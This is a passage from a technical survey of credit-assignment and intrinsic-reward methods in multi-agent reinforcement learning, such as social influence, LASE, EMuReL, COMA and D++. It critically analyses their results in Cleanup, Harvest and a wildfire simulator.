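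Suppose k walks towards the orchard half the time and stays still the other half. Agent j goes there with probability 0.9 if k walks and 0.1 if k stays, which averages to 0.5. When k walks, its bonus is therefore 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It gets the same bonus for staying still, because that shifts j's behaviour by the same amount. If j ignores k, the bonus is zero.

This bonus uses a counterfactual about another agent's behaviour, whereas a difference reward uses one about the group's result. In the first experiment, a central program computed the bonus with direct access to the other agents' policies. In a later experiment, each agent learned to predict the others' next actions from their observed actions and computed its own bonus. It counted only the agents within its view, whose actions it could predict more reliably.

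Agents with the bonus had a higher collective return than agents without it in both Cleanup and Harvest. With learned predictions, they also exceeded the returns Jaques and colleagues quote for inequity aversion, 275 in Cleanup and 750 in Harvest. Control agents that learned to predict the others but got no bonus did better than ordinary independent learners but worse than the agents with the bonus, so prediction alone does not explain the result. The experimenters left out Harvest runs in which an agent never learned to collect apples, because having one fewer harvester raises the collective return.

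One of the successful Cleanup agents learned to move only when it was going for an apple, so other agents could tell from its movement whether there were apples beyond their view. The bonus also worked as intended in a simpler test in which one agent could free another from a box. An agent with the bonus opened the box in 88% of episodes, while one without it never did.

The formula does not depend on whether the other agent benefits. An agent that scares a neighbour away from an apple tree gets the same bonus as one that leads it to food, if both shift the neighbour's action probabilities by the same amount. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence may be non-cooperative and that the result may depend on the game.

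"Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning" argues that influencing other agents through messages is safer than influencing them through actions, because a listener trained only on its own reward can ignore messages that don't help it. In its experiments, the agents that messages influenced most tended to earn more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. However, the same agents met repeatedly, so a misleading speaker would have lost its influence, whereas a speaker could still gain by lying in a single encounter.

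### The niceness network

An agent can use its own expected return to measure whether another agent's action helped or harmed it. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) used such a measure in *The Imitation Game* to teach agents reciprocity. One agent in each group, the innovator, learns only from its own reward. The others, the imitators, also get a reward for treating the innovator as well as it treats them.

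Each imitator trains a "niceness network" with two outputs. V predicts the imitator's own future return from the innovator's situation, and Q predicts it from the innovator's situation and action. The niceness of the action is the difference:

n(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

If an imitator expects a return of 10 but would expect 12 once the innovator starts cleaning, cleaning has a niceness of 2. To calculate this, the imitator needs the innovator's states and actions, but not its rewards.

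The imitator keeps a running total of the innovator's niceness, in which older actions count for less. It also estimates how nice it has been to the innovator by feeding its own states and actions into the network. Its extra reward is the negative square of the difference between the two totals. This makes the imitator respond to selfish behaviour with selfish behaviour, so the innovator has a reason to cooperate.

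Using the network in both directions assumes that the imitator and the innovator affect each other in the same way through their actions. This is reasonable only if they have the same abilities and rewards.

*Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, the longer version of the paper, checks the learned values in Coins, a two-agent game. An agent gains 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. The network gave an average niceness of −0.35 for taking the other agent's coin and almost exactly zero for taking one's own. These values are ranked correctly, though −0.35 is much smaller in magnitude than the immediate loss of 2.

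In Cleanup, groups with one innovator and four imitators did far better than selfish groups. In one typical episode, the innovator periodically went to clean the river and several imitators joined it. When Eccles and colleagues continued training copies of a trained innovator together without imitators, cleaning and returns quickly fell, because the innovator had learned to cooperate only while doing so increased its own reward.

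In Harvest, the groups first depleted the orchard and later recovered. Agents that matched a handwritten measure of sustainable harvesting recovered faster and did better than those that had to learn what counts as nice. In Cleanup, the learned version also made the imitators less responsive. On a measure of how strongly one agent's behaviour affects another's, the innovator's influence on imitators was 0.97 with a handwritten measure and 0.35 with the niceness network, compared with 0.27 between selfish agents.

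The imitators also got a penalty for choosing actions that the innovator would rarely choose, because the network had seen few examples of them. With this penalty alone, groups did no better than selfish ones. With the niceness reward alone, they sometimes cooperated, but less consistently than with both.

### Paying agents that help

Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, also had agents estimate how others affect them, but used the estimates to decide how much reward to give away. Their method, LASE, uses this formula for the share of its reward that agent i gives to agent j:

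wᵢⱼ = [Qᵢ(a) − Σ p(a′ⱼ) Qᵢ(a with a′ⱼ in place of aⱼ)] / M

Qᵢ(a) is the return that agent i expects given everyone's actual actions. The sum is the average return i would expect if it didn't know agent j's action, with each action j might take weighted by p, the probability i assigns to it. M is N − 1 times the difference between the highest and lowest returns i could expect depending on j's action. If the result is negative, i gives j nothing. Agent i needs its own rewards and observations and the others' actions, and it guesses what j sees to predict what j will do.

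Suppose one of four agents expects a return of 10 if another agent cleans and 4 if it does not, and thinks both are equally likely. The average is 7, so when the other agent cleans, the first agent gives it (10 − 7)/(3 × 6), or one sixth, of its own reward at that step.

Under this formula, a reliable cleaner gets less than one whose cleaning is a surprise. If the giver is certain that the other agent will clean, the average is also 10 and the gift is zero. In practice the predictions are imperfect, and a LASE agent playing with three scripted agents gave more to one that always cleaned than to one that always went for apples. But the effect may still be real, because when Kong and colleagues replaced the predictions with equal probabilities for all actions, agents in Cleanup gave away about 46% of their rewards instead of 35%. The group did only slightly worse.

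In a Cleanup run with four LASE agents, one agent did all the cleaning and earned nothing from the game, but it received the most gifts. Equality was 0.80, compared with 0.50 for agents trained on the group's reward. The 0.80 must include the gifts, because equality can't exceed 0.75 when one of four agents has nothing. As with taxes, the cleaner is better off only if the agents actually hand over their rewards.

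Agents trained on the group's reward still earned a higher total reward than LASE in Cleanup. Inequity aversion did worse than LASE, and social influence hardly improved on independent learners. This last finding conflicts with the result from Jaques and colleagues, but this version of Cleanup had a smaller map and no beams, and agents had to walk onto the waste to remove it.

Kong and colleagues also put a single LASE agent among three independent learners. Its gifts led one of the others to clean. An agent trained on the group's total reward raised that total by a similar amount, but it did all the cleaning itself and earned nothing.

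### The cleaner and the idle agent

The table applies each signal to the two agents from the start of this section, both of which finished with no apples.

| Signal | Cleaner compared with idle agent | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion | Same | Both are equally far behind the agents that ate |
| Altruism and fairness | Same | Both have the same return, and the others' returns are the same for each |
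| Self-referenced estimates | Same without the look-ahead | Neither did anything that earns a reward |
| Social influence | Could go either way | Only changes in others' next actions count |
| Niceness network | Cleaner higher | Cleaning raises the return another agent expects |
| LASE | Cleaner higher, unless fully predictable | Cleaning raises the return another agent expects |

The look-ahead does not solve the problem for self-referenced estimates, because it measures how much reward an agent can expect, not how much it contributed. An idle agent standing in the orchard is closer to the new apples than the cleaner is, so it can expect more reward.

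Social influence rewards can favour an idle agent over one that cleans. Cleaning changes other agents' behaviour mainly later, once apples have grown, and the version with learned predictions does not count influence on agents out of view. Standing still can affect others immediately, as it did when an agent in Cleanup used its movements as a signal.

Agents can still learn to clean from a signal that is the same for the agent that cleans and the agent that stays idle. An altruistic agent's utility rises after it cleans because the others' returns rise, and over many episodes it can learn the connection. But the idle agent's utility rises at the same time for the same reason, so the signal doesn't identify which agent caused the increase. The group reward has the same credit assignment problem.

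The niceness network and LASE avoid this by rating a particular agent's action, but they rate it by its value to the rating agent. An agent that never gets to eat the extra apples would assign no value to the cleaning. Both methods also need a network that has learned how cleaning leads to apples many steps later. Measuring the change in the river directly would not require learning that link.

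## Estimating how much each agent changed the environment

Inequity aversion does not distinguish between agents with equal rewards, even if only one of them cleaned the river. Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi designed EMuReL (Environmental-impact Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning) to correct this. Each agent estimates how much every other agent's last action changed its surroundings, then multiplies that agent's reward by the estimate before comparing the result with its own reward.

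In traffic, for example, a car's environmental impact would be the difference between the current congestion on the road and the congestion without that car.

### From views to impact scores

At every time step, agent k does the following for each other agent j:

1. It compresses its previous view, an image of the squares around it, into a short list of numbers called features.
2. It predicts the features of its current view from the earlier features and the actions that all the agents have just taken.
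3. It repeats the prediction with agent j's action left out.
4. It takes half the squared distance between the two predictions and rescales the result to between 0 and 1.

Before rescaling, the impact is

dⱼ = ½ ‖prediction with everyone − prediction without j‖²

Suppose there are only two features, the number of apples in view and the amount of waste. (Real features don't have such clear meanings.) k predicts 6 apples and 3 units of waste with everyone's actions included, and 6 apples and 5 units of waste with j's action left out. The predictions differ only in waste, by 2 units, so the unscaled impact is ½ × 2² = 2.

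This relies on two models trained together with the compression step. The design extends the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, which Pathak and colleagues introduced in 2017 for single agents.

The forward model makes the predictions in steps 2 and 3. The agent trains it by comparing the predicted features with the features of the view it actually gets. With this training alone, the agent could compress every image into the same numbers, which would make the predictions perfectly accurate but useless.

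The inverse model guards against that. It predicts the agents' actions from the features before and after a step. It can do this only if the features retain the effects of those actions, such as a missing apple or a newly clean strip of river. The features can omit scenery that no action affects.

The forward model also needs information about what is outside the agent's view, since another agent may be about to enter it. EMuReL therefore adopts the network that Jaques and colleagues used to predict other agents' next actions. To predict these actions well, the network must track where the other agents are and what they are doing, so its memory serves as a rough estimate of the state of the whole map. The forward model takes this memory as an additional input.

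Each agent has its own copy of these networks, so no central program has to compute the impacts. But every agent needs access to all the others' actions, including those of agents it can't observe.

### What removing an agent means

Agent k leaves agent j out by setting the forward model's input weights for j's action to zero. The idea comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a neural network. Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi stress that removing an agent differs from having it do nothing. An agent that stands still can have a positive impact when the comparison is with its removal, but its impact would always be zero if the comparison were with doing nothing.

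The removal is only partial because both predictions start from the same previous view, which may still show j's body and the results of j's earlier actions. If j has spent 50 steps cleaning the river, the river is clean in both predictions. j gets credit for each patch of waste when it disappears, but not for the clean water afterwards or the apples that grow later. A difference reward has the same problem when the designer removes an agent only from the current step.

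The forward model is also never trained on examples with a missing agent, because all the agents are always in the game. Suppose its first layer adds up a constant and one number for each agent's action, as an ordinary layer would. Raising the numbers for all of j's possible actions by 5 and lowering the constant by 5 changes nothing while j is present, but makes the sum 5 lower when k leaves j out. The original and altered networks fit the training data equally well but can give j very different impacts, so good predictions aren't enough to show that the impact scores are right.

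### How impact changes the penalty

EMuReL puts the impacts into the formula for inequity aversion. The intrinsic reward of agent k is

iₖ = −(α/(N − 1)) Σⱼ≠ₖ max(dⱼwⱼ − wₖ, 0) − (β/(N − 1)) Σⱼ≠ₖ max(wₖ − dⱼwⱼ, 0)

Here w is the running total of an agent's recent rewards, α is the weight on envy, and β is the weight on guilt. When every impact is set to 1, the formula reduces to plain inequity aversion.

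Suppose two agents each have a running total of 10. Under plain inequity aversion, neither is penalized. If one estimates the other's impact at 0.3, it counts the other's total as 3. It is now 7 ahead, so it receives a guilt penalty of 7β, or 0.35 with the β of 0.05 used in the experiments.

The table shows the guilt penalty for an agent with a total of 10 and one neighbour.

| Neighbour's total | Neighbour's impact | Counts as | Penalty, plain inequity aversion | Penalty, EMuReL |
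|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 3 | 0 | 7β |
| 20 | 0.3 | 6 | 0 | 4β |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 10β | 10β |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10β | 10β |

In the third row, the agent receives a guilt penalty even though its neighbour has earned twice as much. Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi intended this. They call the penalty "social responsibility" and want an agent to take more of it for others who contributed less, including those who earned more. This incentive is strange because it penalises the agent making the comparison and not the neighbour that contributed little.

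The last two rows show the cleaner and the idle agent from the previous section, neither of which has eaten anything. Their impacts are very different, but EMuReL multiplies each impact by a reward of zero, so other agents treat them the same. The impact score can distinguish cleaners from idle agents only if they also eat.

Another problem is that the running total covers many steps, while the impact covers only the last one. Suppose an agent with a total of 10 has an impact of 0.9 while cleaning and 0.1 while walking. Its neighbours count its total as 9 while it cleans and as 1 when it walks to the next patch of waste. Their penalties change suddenly, although the agent is still doing the same job.

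### Results in Cleanup and Harvest

Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi compared EMuReL with inequity aversion, social influence (the bonus for changing what others do) and baseline agents trained on their own reward. They trained five agents with PPO in Cleanup and four agents with A3C in Harvest. The figures for EMuReL and inequity aversion come from versions with guilt but no envy.

| Method | Cleanup | Harvest |
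|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 484.4 | 622.2 |
| Inequity aversion | 431.7 | 494.7 |
| Social influence | 554.2 | 475.5 |
| EMuReL | 663.2 | 685.5 |

EMuReL had the highest collective return in both games. According to the abstract, it outperformed inequity aversion by 54% in Cleanup and 39% in Harvest, and social influence by 20% and 44%. The abstract of the 2024 journal version, in *Applied Sciences*, has the same percentages.

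The method's wide margins over inequity aversion and social influence exaggerate its benefit, because both were weak baselines. In both games, inequity aversion did worse than training each agent on its own reward, and social influence also did worse than this in Harvest. The method's gain over the best alternative was 20% in Cleanup and 10% in Harvest.

Inequity aversion's poor result in Cleanup is surprising, since guilt had worked well there for Hughes and colleagues. In Harvest, envy had worked better for them, so the Harvest column compares EMuReL with the weaker form of inequity aversion. Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi also trained envious versions of both methods in Harvest, with α at 5, and found that EMuReL with guilt did best overall. Its score of 685.5 is still below the 750 that Jaques and colleagues quote for inequity aversion in that game, but group size and software differed,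 so the comparison is loose.

For Cleanup, Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi trained each method 15 times, dropped its best and worst runs, and averaged the other 13. This doesn't obviously favour any method, but it hides the most extreme failures and makes results look steadier. They report that EMuReL varied least, but that comparison also excludes the dropped runs. The Harvest figures are averages over only five runs, which is weak evidence for a 10% gain. They probably used so few runs because each one took between 10 and 28 days.

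The Cleanup result also depends on how long the agents trained. Agents trained on their own reward or with inequity aversion improved quickly and then slowed down, while those with EMuReL or social influence improved more steadily. EMuReL took a lasting lead only after 215 million steps, or 215,000 episodes, so another method could have come first in a shorter experiment. In Harvest, EMuReL moved ahead after about 10 million steps, and all the learning curves were nearly flat after 20 million.

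The choice of learning algorithm mattered even more. When Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi used PPO in Harvest, all four methods did about equally well. EMuReL's network builds on Heemskerk's (2020) master's thesis, *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, which had already found no conclusive evidence that intrinsic rewards make a difference with PPO in either game. Heemskerk also found that PPO fails in Harvest, but had not tuned its settings. Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi then tried A3C because earlier papers had reported higher scores with it. This was a sensible reason to switch, but EMuReL's advantage in Harvest appeared with only one of the two algorithms they tried.

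### One agent does the cleaning

EMuReL increased the number of apples without making their division much fairer. Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi plot equality in Cleanup as a curve but give no final figures. They say in the abstract that the level of cooperation was the same as under the other two methods, and in the introduction that it was slightly higher.

In videos of one of the last Cleanup episodes, one trained agent did the cleaning. It travelled the whole length of the river, clearing the widest strip it could with each use of the cleaning beam, then went into the orchard and ate apples on its way back. The other four stayed in the orchard and ate. No agent used the fining beam or blocked another's path to the apples.

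Guo and colleagues measure how evenly five language-model players share the cleaning, on a scale from 1 (one does everything) to 5 (all do the same amount). The EMuReL group would score about 1. Its cleaner got some of the apples, unlike the full-time cleaners in several other experiments. This makes it hard to tell whether it cleaned because of the guilt penalty or because cleaning this efficiently and eating on the way back benefits the agent itself.

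### What counts as impact

Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi explain the Cleanup result by how much each action changes the environment. An agent that only walks changes nothing except its own position, while an agent that eats an apple also changes the orchard. A cleaner has the largest impact because it changes a large part of the river and makes new apples grow. The other agents therefore feel less guilt towards the cleaner than towards an agent that only walks.

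This explanation describes changes to the whole environment, but the formula measures changes to what agent k can see, one step at a time. An agent deep in the orchard may not see the river, and the apples that grow from cleaning appear later. For that agent, the formula may well give a higher impact to a neighbour eating an apple two squares away than to the cleaner. The memory that tracks the rest of the map might help a little, but one step of cleaning barely changes the chance of seeing a new apple at the next step.

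An agent could also reduce its penalty by moving to where it can see others working. The impacts depend on its own view, so seeing their work should raise their scores and lower its guilt. Nobody has reported agents doing this.

Impact also has no sign. In the earlier example, j removed 2 units of waste and got an unscaled impact of 2. If j had added 2 units instead, the squared distance would have been the same. This may matter little in Cleanup, where the biggest change an agent can make is usually a helpful one. It's a much bigger problem in Harvest, where agents help the group by leaving apples alone. An agent that walks past the last apple in a patch has the same low impact as any other walking agent. An agent that eats that apple changes the view about as much as one that takes an apple from a dense patch. As a result, the agents that deplete the apples fastest have some of the highest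 impacts.

Research on side effects, which Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi mention, uses impact in nearly the opposite way. Designers measure how much an agent has changed its environment to discourage undesired, irreversible changes, such as the death of a patch.

Perhaps the most important limitation is that an agent's impact never enters its own reward. When an agent starts cleaning, the other agents' estimates of its impact may rise and their penalties may fall, but its own reward stays the same. It benefits only later, if the others eat more and this reduces its guilt. Plain inequity aversion already provides this incentive to clean, and EMuReL weakens it for an agent that is ahead. With one neighbour, an extra apple for the neighbour lowers the agent's penalty by β under plain inequity aversion, but by only 0.3β under EMuReL if the neighbour's impact is 0.3. But EMuReL can also give an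 agent this incentive when its neighbour has eaten more, as in the third row of the penalty table.

Other methods use an agent's impact to reward that same agent. *From Kicking to Causality* (2025) introduced a reward for a single agent based on its effect on what it senses. The agent learns how likely outcomes are after a particular action and how likely they are overall, and its reward is the distance between these two distributions. The baseline is the overall distribution of outcomes the agent normally experiences, so the method doesn't need to predict what would happen without the agent. The reward is meant to separate the agent's effects from random events, but like EMuReL's score, it measures the size of an effect and not whether anyone benefits.

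Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, scale how strongly each agent responds to inequality by multiplying both α and β by a number specific to that agent. They suggest a larger number for agents whose actions can affect the environment more. These agents then face heavier penalties themselves, whereas in EMuReL an agent's impact changes only its neighbours' penalties. The multiplier reflects an agent's potential rather than actual impact. The experimenter chooses it by hand, though Demir and colleagues suggest that agents could learn it in future work.

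Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi also acknowledge that they did not test the method against more recent ones or in other environments. They note that agents need access to everyone's actions, that training takes a long time, and that the method handles only a fixed list of possible actions. As with plain inequity aversion, agents also need to see everyone's rewards.

### Would a constant work as well?

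EMuReL might help for a reason that has nothing to do with who changed the environment. Impacts are never above 1, so multiplying a neighbour's total by its impact can only shrink it. An agent's guilt penalty is therefore never smaller than under plain inequity aversion with the same β, and it is often larger. (The exception is a neighbour whose total is negative after a fine, but the agents in the videos did not fine each other.)

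If all the impacts were zero, each agent would lose β times its own running total at every step, regardless of what the others had earned. This would only penalize eating, which would make the orchard less attractive relative to the river in Cleanup and give agents a reason to pick more slowly in Harvest. The penalty could raise the collective return in both games without any information about other agents. In the Harvest control by Mohamed and colleagues, rescaling an agent's own reward raised the collective return.

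A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Four harvesters each have a running total of 10 and an impact of 0.2, and a cleaner has a total of 4 and an impact of 0.9. The last column replaces all five impacts with their average, 0.34, so it contains no information about how much each agent changed the environment.

| Guilt penalty at one step (β = 0.05) | Plain inequity aversion | EMuReL | Same impact for everyone |
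|---|---|---|---|
| Each harvester | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Cleaner | 0 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The harvesters' penalty rises almost fivefold under EMuReL, but nearly all of the increase remains when every agent is assigned the same constant impact. The cleaner does worse under EMuReL than with the constant because it is penalized for the low impact of the harvesters around it. The estimates therefore make cleaning less attractive in this example.

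The size of the penalty depends on how the agents rescale the impacts. The method subtracts the smallest value and divides by the range, so unscaled impacts of 2, 3 and 12 become 0, 0.1 and 1. Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi do not specify which impacts the smallest and largest values come from. If they come from all the agents at a single step, the agent with the smallest impact always gets zero, even when it contributed nearly as much as the rest. If they come from a long stretch of play, one unusually large change could push almost every other impact towards zero. Either way, the rescaling alone could make the penalty for eating much larger.

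There is some evidence against this explanation. Plain inequity aversion also penalizes agents that are ahead, though less heavily, and it did worse than own reward in both games. For the explanation to hold, a heavier penalty would have to do better than own reward. This is possible, since the plain penalty disappears when agents are equal and a penalty on eating doesn't, but the results don't directly support it.

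The additional networks may also explain the result. Learning to predict what happens next can help an agent even if the predictions never affect its reward, as it did for the control agents of Jaques and colleagues. EMuReL agents learn to predict others' actions, the next view and which actions caused a change, while baseline agents learn none of these. But Heemskerk's agents had similar networks and showed no conclusive benefit with PPO, the algorithm that EMuReL used in Cleanup.

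Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi also ran ablations, in which they took out parts of the method, and report that every key ingredient was necessary. They put the details in a supplement. Taking out the impact scores can't settle whether the estimates matter, because it also takes away the heavier charge on eating. Three other controls would separate the explanations:

- **Use the same impact for everyone**, set to the average that EMuReL agents estimate. If the group does as well as before, the heavier charge explains the gain.
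- **Shuffle the impacts among the other agents at each step.** This keeps their sizes and their variation over time but removes the information about who caused which change. A clear drop in the collective return would be the best evidence that this information helps.
- **Keep all the networks but set α and β to zero**, so that the agents still learn to make the predictions but receive no intrinsic reward. Any remaining advantage over the baseline would come from the additional training.

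## What happens when the estimates are wrong

Impact scores and difference rewards both compare what happened with what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. A learned estimate of that alternative can be inaccurate. Even an exact calculation can mislead agents, for example when either of two agents' actions alone would have produced the result, or when the damage from an action appears much later.

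### Getting the missing outcome

If the group's result has a known formula, as in the pasture game, the designer can calculate the outcome without an agent. Without a formula, the designer of a computer simulation can return it to an earlier moment, change one agent's action and run it again. Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, notes that Kagan Tumer and Adrian Agogino did this for air traffic in 2007, with an extra run for each agent. The simulator also has to restore its random number generator so that both runs use the same random numbers. Moghaddasi tested the effect of this in a simulated wildfire by comparing runs with and without one agent's firefighting. When the two runs used different random numbers, the variance of the agent's estimated contribution was 934 times larger. In addition, 47% of the estimates were negative,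 although firefighting can never increase burning in this simulation.

When a replay isn't possible, agents have to estimate the missing outcome with a learned model. In *Local Approximation of Difference Evaluation Functions*, Colby, Duchow-Pressley and colleagues had agents estimate the group's result from local information. EMuReL also uses a learned forward model in place of a replay.

### COMA

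The best-known learned substitute is COMA, which Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues developed in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) for teams that share one reward. They tested it on battles in the video game StarCraft, which they could not reset to an arbitrary moment. Even where replays are possible, COMA does not require a separate replay for each agent or a default action chosen by the designer for comparison.

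It trains a central critic, Q, which sees the full state s and every agent's action, and predicts the team's future return. The credit for agent i's action is

Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(b) Q(s, a with b in place of aᵢ)

Here a stands for the actions the agents took, and πᵢ(b) is the probability that agent i chooses action b. Suppose the critic predicts a return of 10 if an agent cleans and 6 if it harvests, and the agent cleans a quarter of the time. The average is 7, so cleaning gets a credit of 3 and harvesting gets −1.

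As with the difference reward, the subtracted term doesn't depend on the agent's own action, so COMA agents still pursue the team's reward. Subtracting the term only removes noise, which helps with the credit problem but not the incentive problem.

The table shows how often teams won four kinds of StarCraft battle. The method in the middle row uses a central critic but subtracts the same ordinary estimate of the team's return for every agent.

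| Method | 3 marines | 5 marines | 5 wraiths | 2 dragoons, 3 zealots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate critics (better of two versions) | 56% | 63% | 57% | 27% |
| Central critic, ordinary baseline | 83% | 71% | 76% | 39% |
| COMA | 87% | 81% | 82% | 47% |

The counterfactual added 4 to 10 percentage points. In three of the four battles, the central critic had already added more than that. COMA has been very influential, but according to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), few people use it now because newer methods tend to do better.

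*Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2020) compared COMA with exact difference rewards and with difference rewards from a learned model of the team's immediate reward. In one task, agents spread out to cover landmarks, and in the other they chased a randomly moving prey. Agents with exact difference rewards learned good policies at every team size. Agents with the learned reward model did nearly as well in the chase but fell behind in the landmark task when teams were larger. With larger teams, COMA did worse than the learned reward model in both tasks, and in the chase with five or eight agents it also did worse than independent learners.

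Castellini and colleagues suggest that COMA's critic is harder to learn than a reward model. The return it predicts depends on how all the agents will behave later, which keeps changing as they learn, while the reward for a given state and set of actions stays the same. Both models also have to predict the results of rarely taken actions from few examples. When the experimenters added random errors to the exact rewards, errors that were as often too high as too low mostly cancelled out. Blanking out some of the rewards did much more harm.

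### Grading credit in a simulated wildfire

Researchers usually judge a critic by how well it predicts the team's return or by how well the agents it trains perform, but neither test shows whether the critic gives a single action the right credit. To measure this directly, Moghaddasi built FLARE, a wildfire simulator that can replay any moment with the same random events.

Eight agents (four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft) fight a fire on a 64 by 64 grid for up to 100 steps. At each step, an agent chooses one of 20 combinations of a move and a way of fighting the fire. The burn score is the time each cell spent burning, capped and averaged over the map, so lower is better.

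Moghaddasi trained the agents with MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams. In three of the comparisons, only the reward changed:

- **Shared reward:** every agent gets the team's reward.
- **Local reward:** each agent is paid for every cell it treats on or next to the fire.
- **Exact credit:** the simulator replays the step without the agent's firefighting, and the agent gets the amount of burning it prevented in that step.

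A fourth version replaced MAPPO's usual learning signal with credit from a COMA-style critic. Each version was trained eight times with different random seeds, then tested on 30 new fires. The table shows the average of each version's middle four runs.

| Feedback | Burn score |
|---|---|
| Shared reward | 26.6% |
| Local reward | 24.7% |
| Exact one-step credit | 20.9% |
| Learned credit | 27.0% |

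Exact credit beat both the shared and the local reward in all eight pairs of runs with the same seed. This is good evidence that the estimate itself can help, because the agents had the same goal and learning algorithm in every run. The crude local reward, which uses no counterfactual, achieved a third of the improvement. When Moghaddasi made ground crews carry their own water and let them start firelines from burned ground, the scores were 21.2% with shared reward, 17.5% with local reward and 11.3% with exact credit.

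Learned credit did no better than the shared reward. This could be partly because four of the eight teams trained on learned credit stopped learning after their networks' outputs passed a built-in limit. But even without the limit, learned credit did worse, at 27.3% against 26.6% for the shared reward.

Moghaddasi then tested the critics from the four runs that had not got stuck. For each agent at a saved moment, the simulator played out all 20 actions to the end of the episode, 16 times each. The critics predicted the team's return well, with an R² between 0.91 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect. But the credit they gave to single actions was 9 to 16 times too large. At earlier moments in the episode, with 64 replays per action, it was 20 to 42 times too large. Giving every action zero credit would have been more accurate. The true ratios are even higher, because random error in the replays makes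 the true credit look larger than it is.

A critic can predict the team's return well but estimate an action's credit badly, because a single action barely changes the return. An error that is small relative to the return can therefore be much larger than the credit. In one of the four runs, the critic's typical error in predicting the return was about 0.012, over 80 times the typical true credit of an action, which was about 0.00014.

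The exaggeration alone doesn't explain why the agents learned badly. PPO rescales credit before using it, so multiplying every credit by 20 would change nothing. The order in which the critics rank the actions matters more. Even with 256 replays per action, the results were too noisy to show whether that order was right, but there are strong signs that it wasn't. The critics ranked the 20 actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, and had done so even before training. They also gave different credits to actions that led to exactly the same result in every replay.

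FLARE has no social dilemma because all eight agents share the same goal, so the results don't show whether accurate credit would make selfish agents cooperate. The measurement problem probably carries over to Cleanup and Harvest, because they also have many agents and long episodes in which one action changes the total very little. The exaggeration could do more harm there. Suppose an action raises an agent's reward by 5 and lowers the others' total by 1. An accurate tax leaves the agent with 4, so it takes the action, as it should, but a tax nine times too large leaves it with −4 and discourages the action. Experimenters could grade EMuReL's impact scores in a similar way, since both games run on a computer.

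### When one agent would have been enough

The remaining problems can arise even with a perfect simulator. Suppose two boats share a fishery that collapses if their total catch exceeds 100 tonnes, and a collapse reduces the group's future catches by 1,000 tonnes. Each boat can take 50 or 150 tonnes. If both take 150, the group's result is 300 − 1,000 = −700 tonnes.

Removing either boat alone doesn't save the fishery, because the other boat's catch is enough to destroy it. Each boat's difference reward is therefore +150, its own catch, and includes no penalty for the collapse. If one boat cuts its catch to 50, the fishery still collapses and that boat's difference reward falls to +50. The boats would do best if both cut back, but neither can raise its reward by cutting back alone.

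*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) builds on a different test from legal philosophy. An agent is responsible if its action is a necessary part of some set of actions that would have been enough to cause the outcome. Each boat is responsible under this test, because its own catch is enough to cause the outcome.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, also assigns blame here. It averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could have joined. The boat that joins first changes the result from 0 to −850, and the second changes it from −850 to −700, a contribution of +150. Each boat's average is −350. If one boat cuts its catch to 50, its Shapley value rises to 50, so it has a reason to catch less.

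Shapley values can reward agents for duplicating work. Suppose two agents in FLARE both wet the same burning cell, which prevents 10 points of damage, when either could have saved it alone. One of them could have saved another cell worth 3 points instead. Under Shapley values, that agent gets 5 points for staying and 3 for moving, so it stays. The difference reward would still give it 3 for moving but 0 for staying, so it would move.

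Calculating Shapley values exactly also takes a lot of computation, because it requires the result for every possible group of agents. Twenty herders can form over a million groups. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) instead removes one agent at a time, partly to avoid this computation.

### When one agent isn't enough

In the opposite case, a result needs several agents at once. Rahmattalabi, Chung and colleagues (2016) studied this in *D++*, where robots explore a planet and an observation counts only if enough of them make it together. If a site needs three robots and only one or two are there, each has a difference reward of zero, because the team gets nothing with or without it. If each robot visits the site 5% of the time by chance, three particular robots meet there only once in 8,000 steps on average. A lone cleaner has the same problem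 in a version of Cleanup where apples grow only if at least three agents clean.

D++ adds imaginary copies of the agent instead of removing it:

D++ᵢ(n) = [G(with n extra copies of i) − G] / n

Suppose an observation is worth 10 and needs three robots. A robot alone at the site needs two copies to complete the observation, so it gets 10/2 = 5. A robot with one real partner needs one copy and gets 10. The method adds copies until the reward rises, but it uses the ordinary difference reward when that is higher. Once three real robots are present, each gets a difference reward of 10.

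Rahmattalabi and colleagues tested teams of 12 robots on sites that needed three or six robots, and D++ outperformed both the difference reward and the team's reward. With D++, though, an agent earns points for results the team doesn't get. In the example, a robot waiting alone earns 5, so it would not leave to complete a real observation worth 4.

Copies are also less useful when a site needs robots of different types. Rahmattalabi and colleagues reported good results with mixed teams, but Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer, in *Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Rewards for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems*, found that mixed teams using standard D++ failed to coordinate. Their agents did over 40% better when they learned which types of partner to imagine than when they chose types at random. Another option is to make the task easy at first. Rockefeller, Mannion and Tumer gradually raised the number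 of agents a task required, and found that adding difference rewards to this training improved performance by up to 56%.

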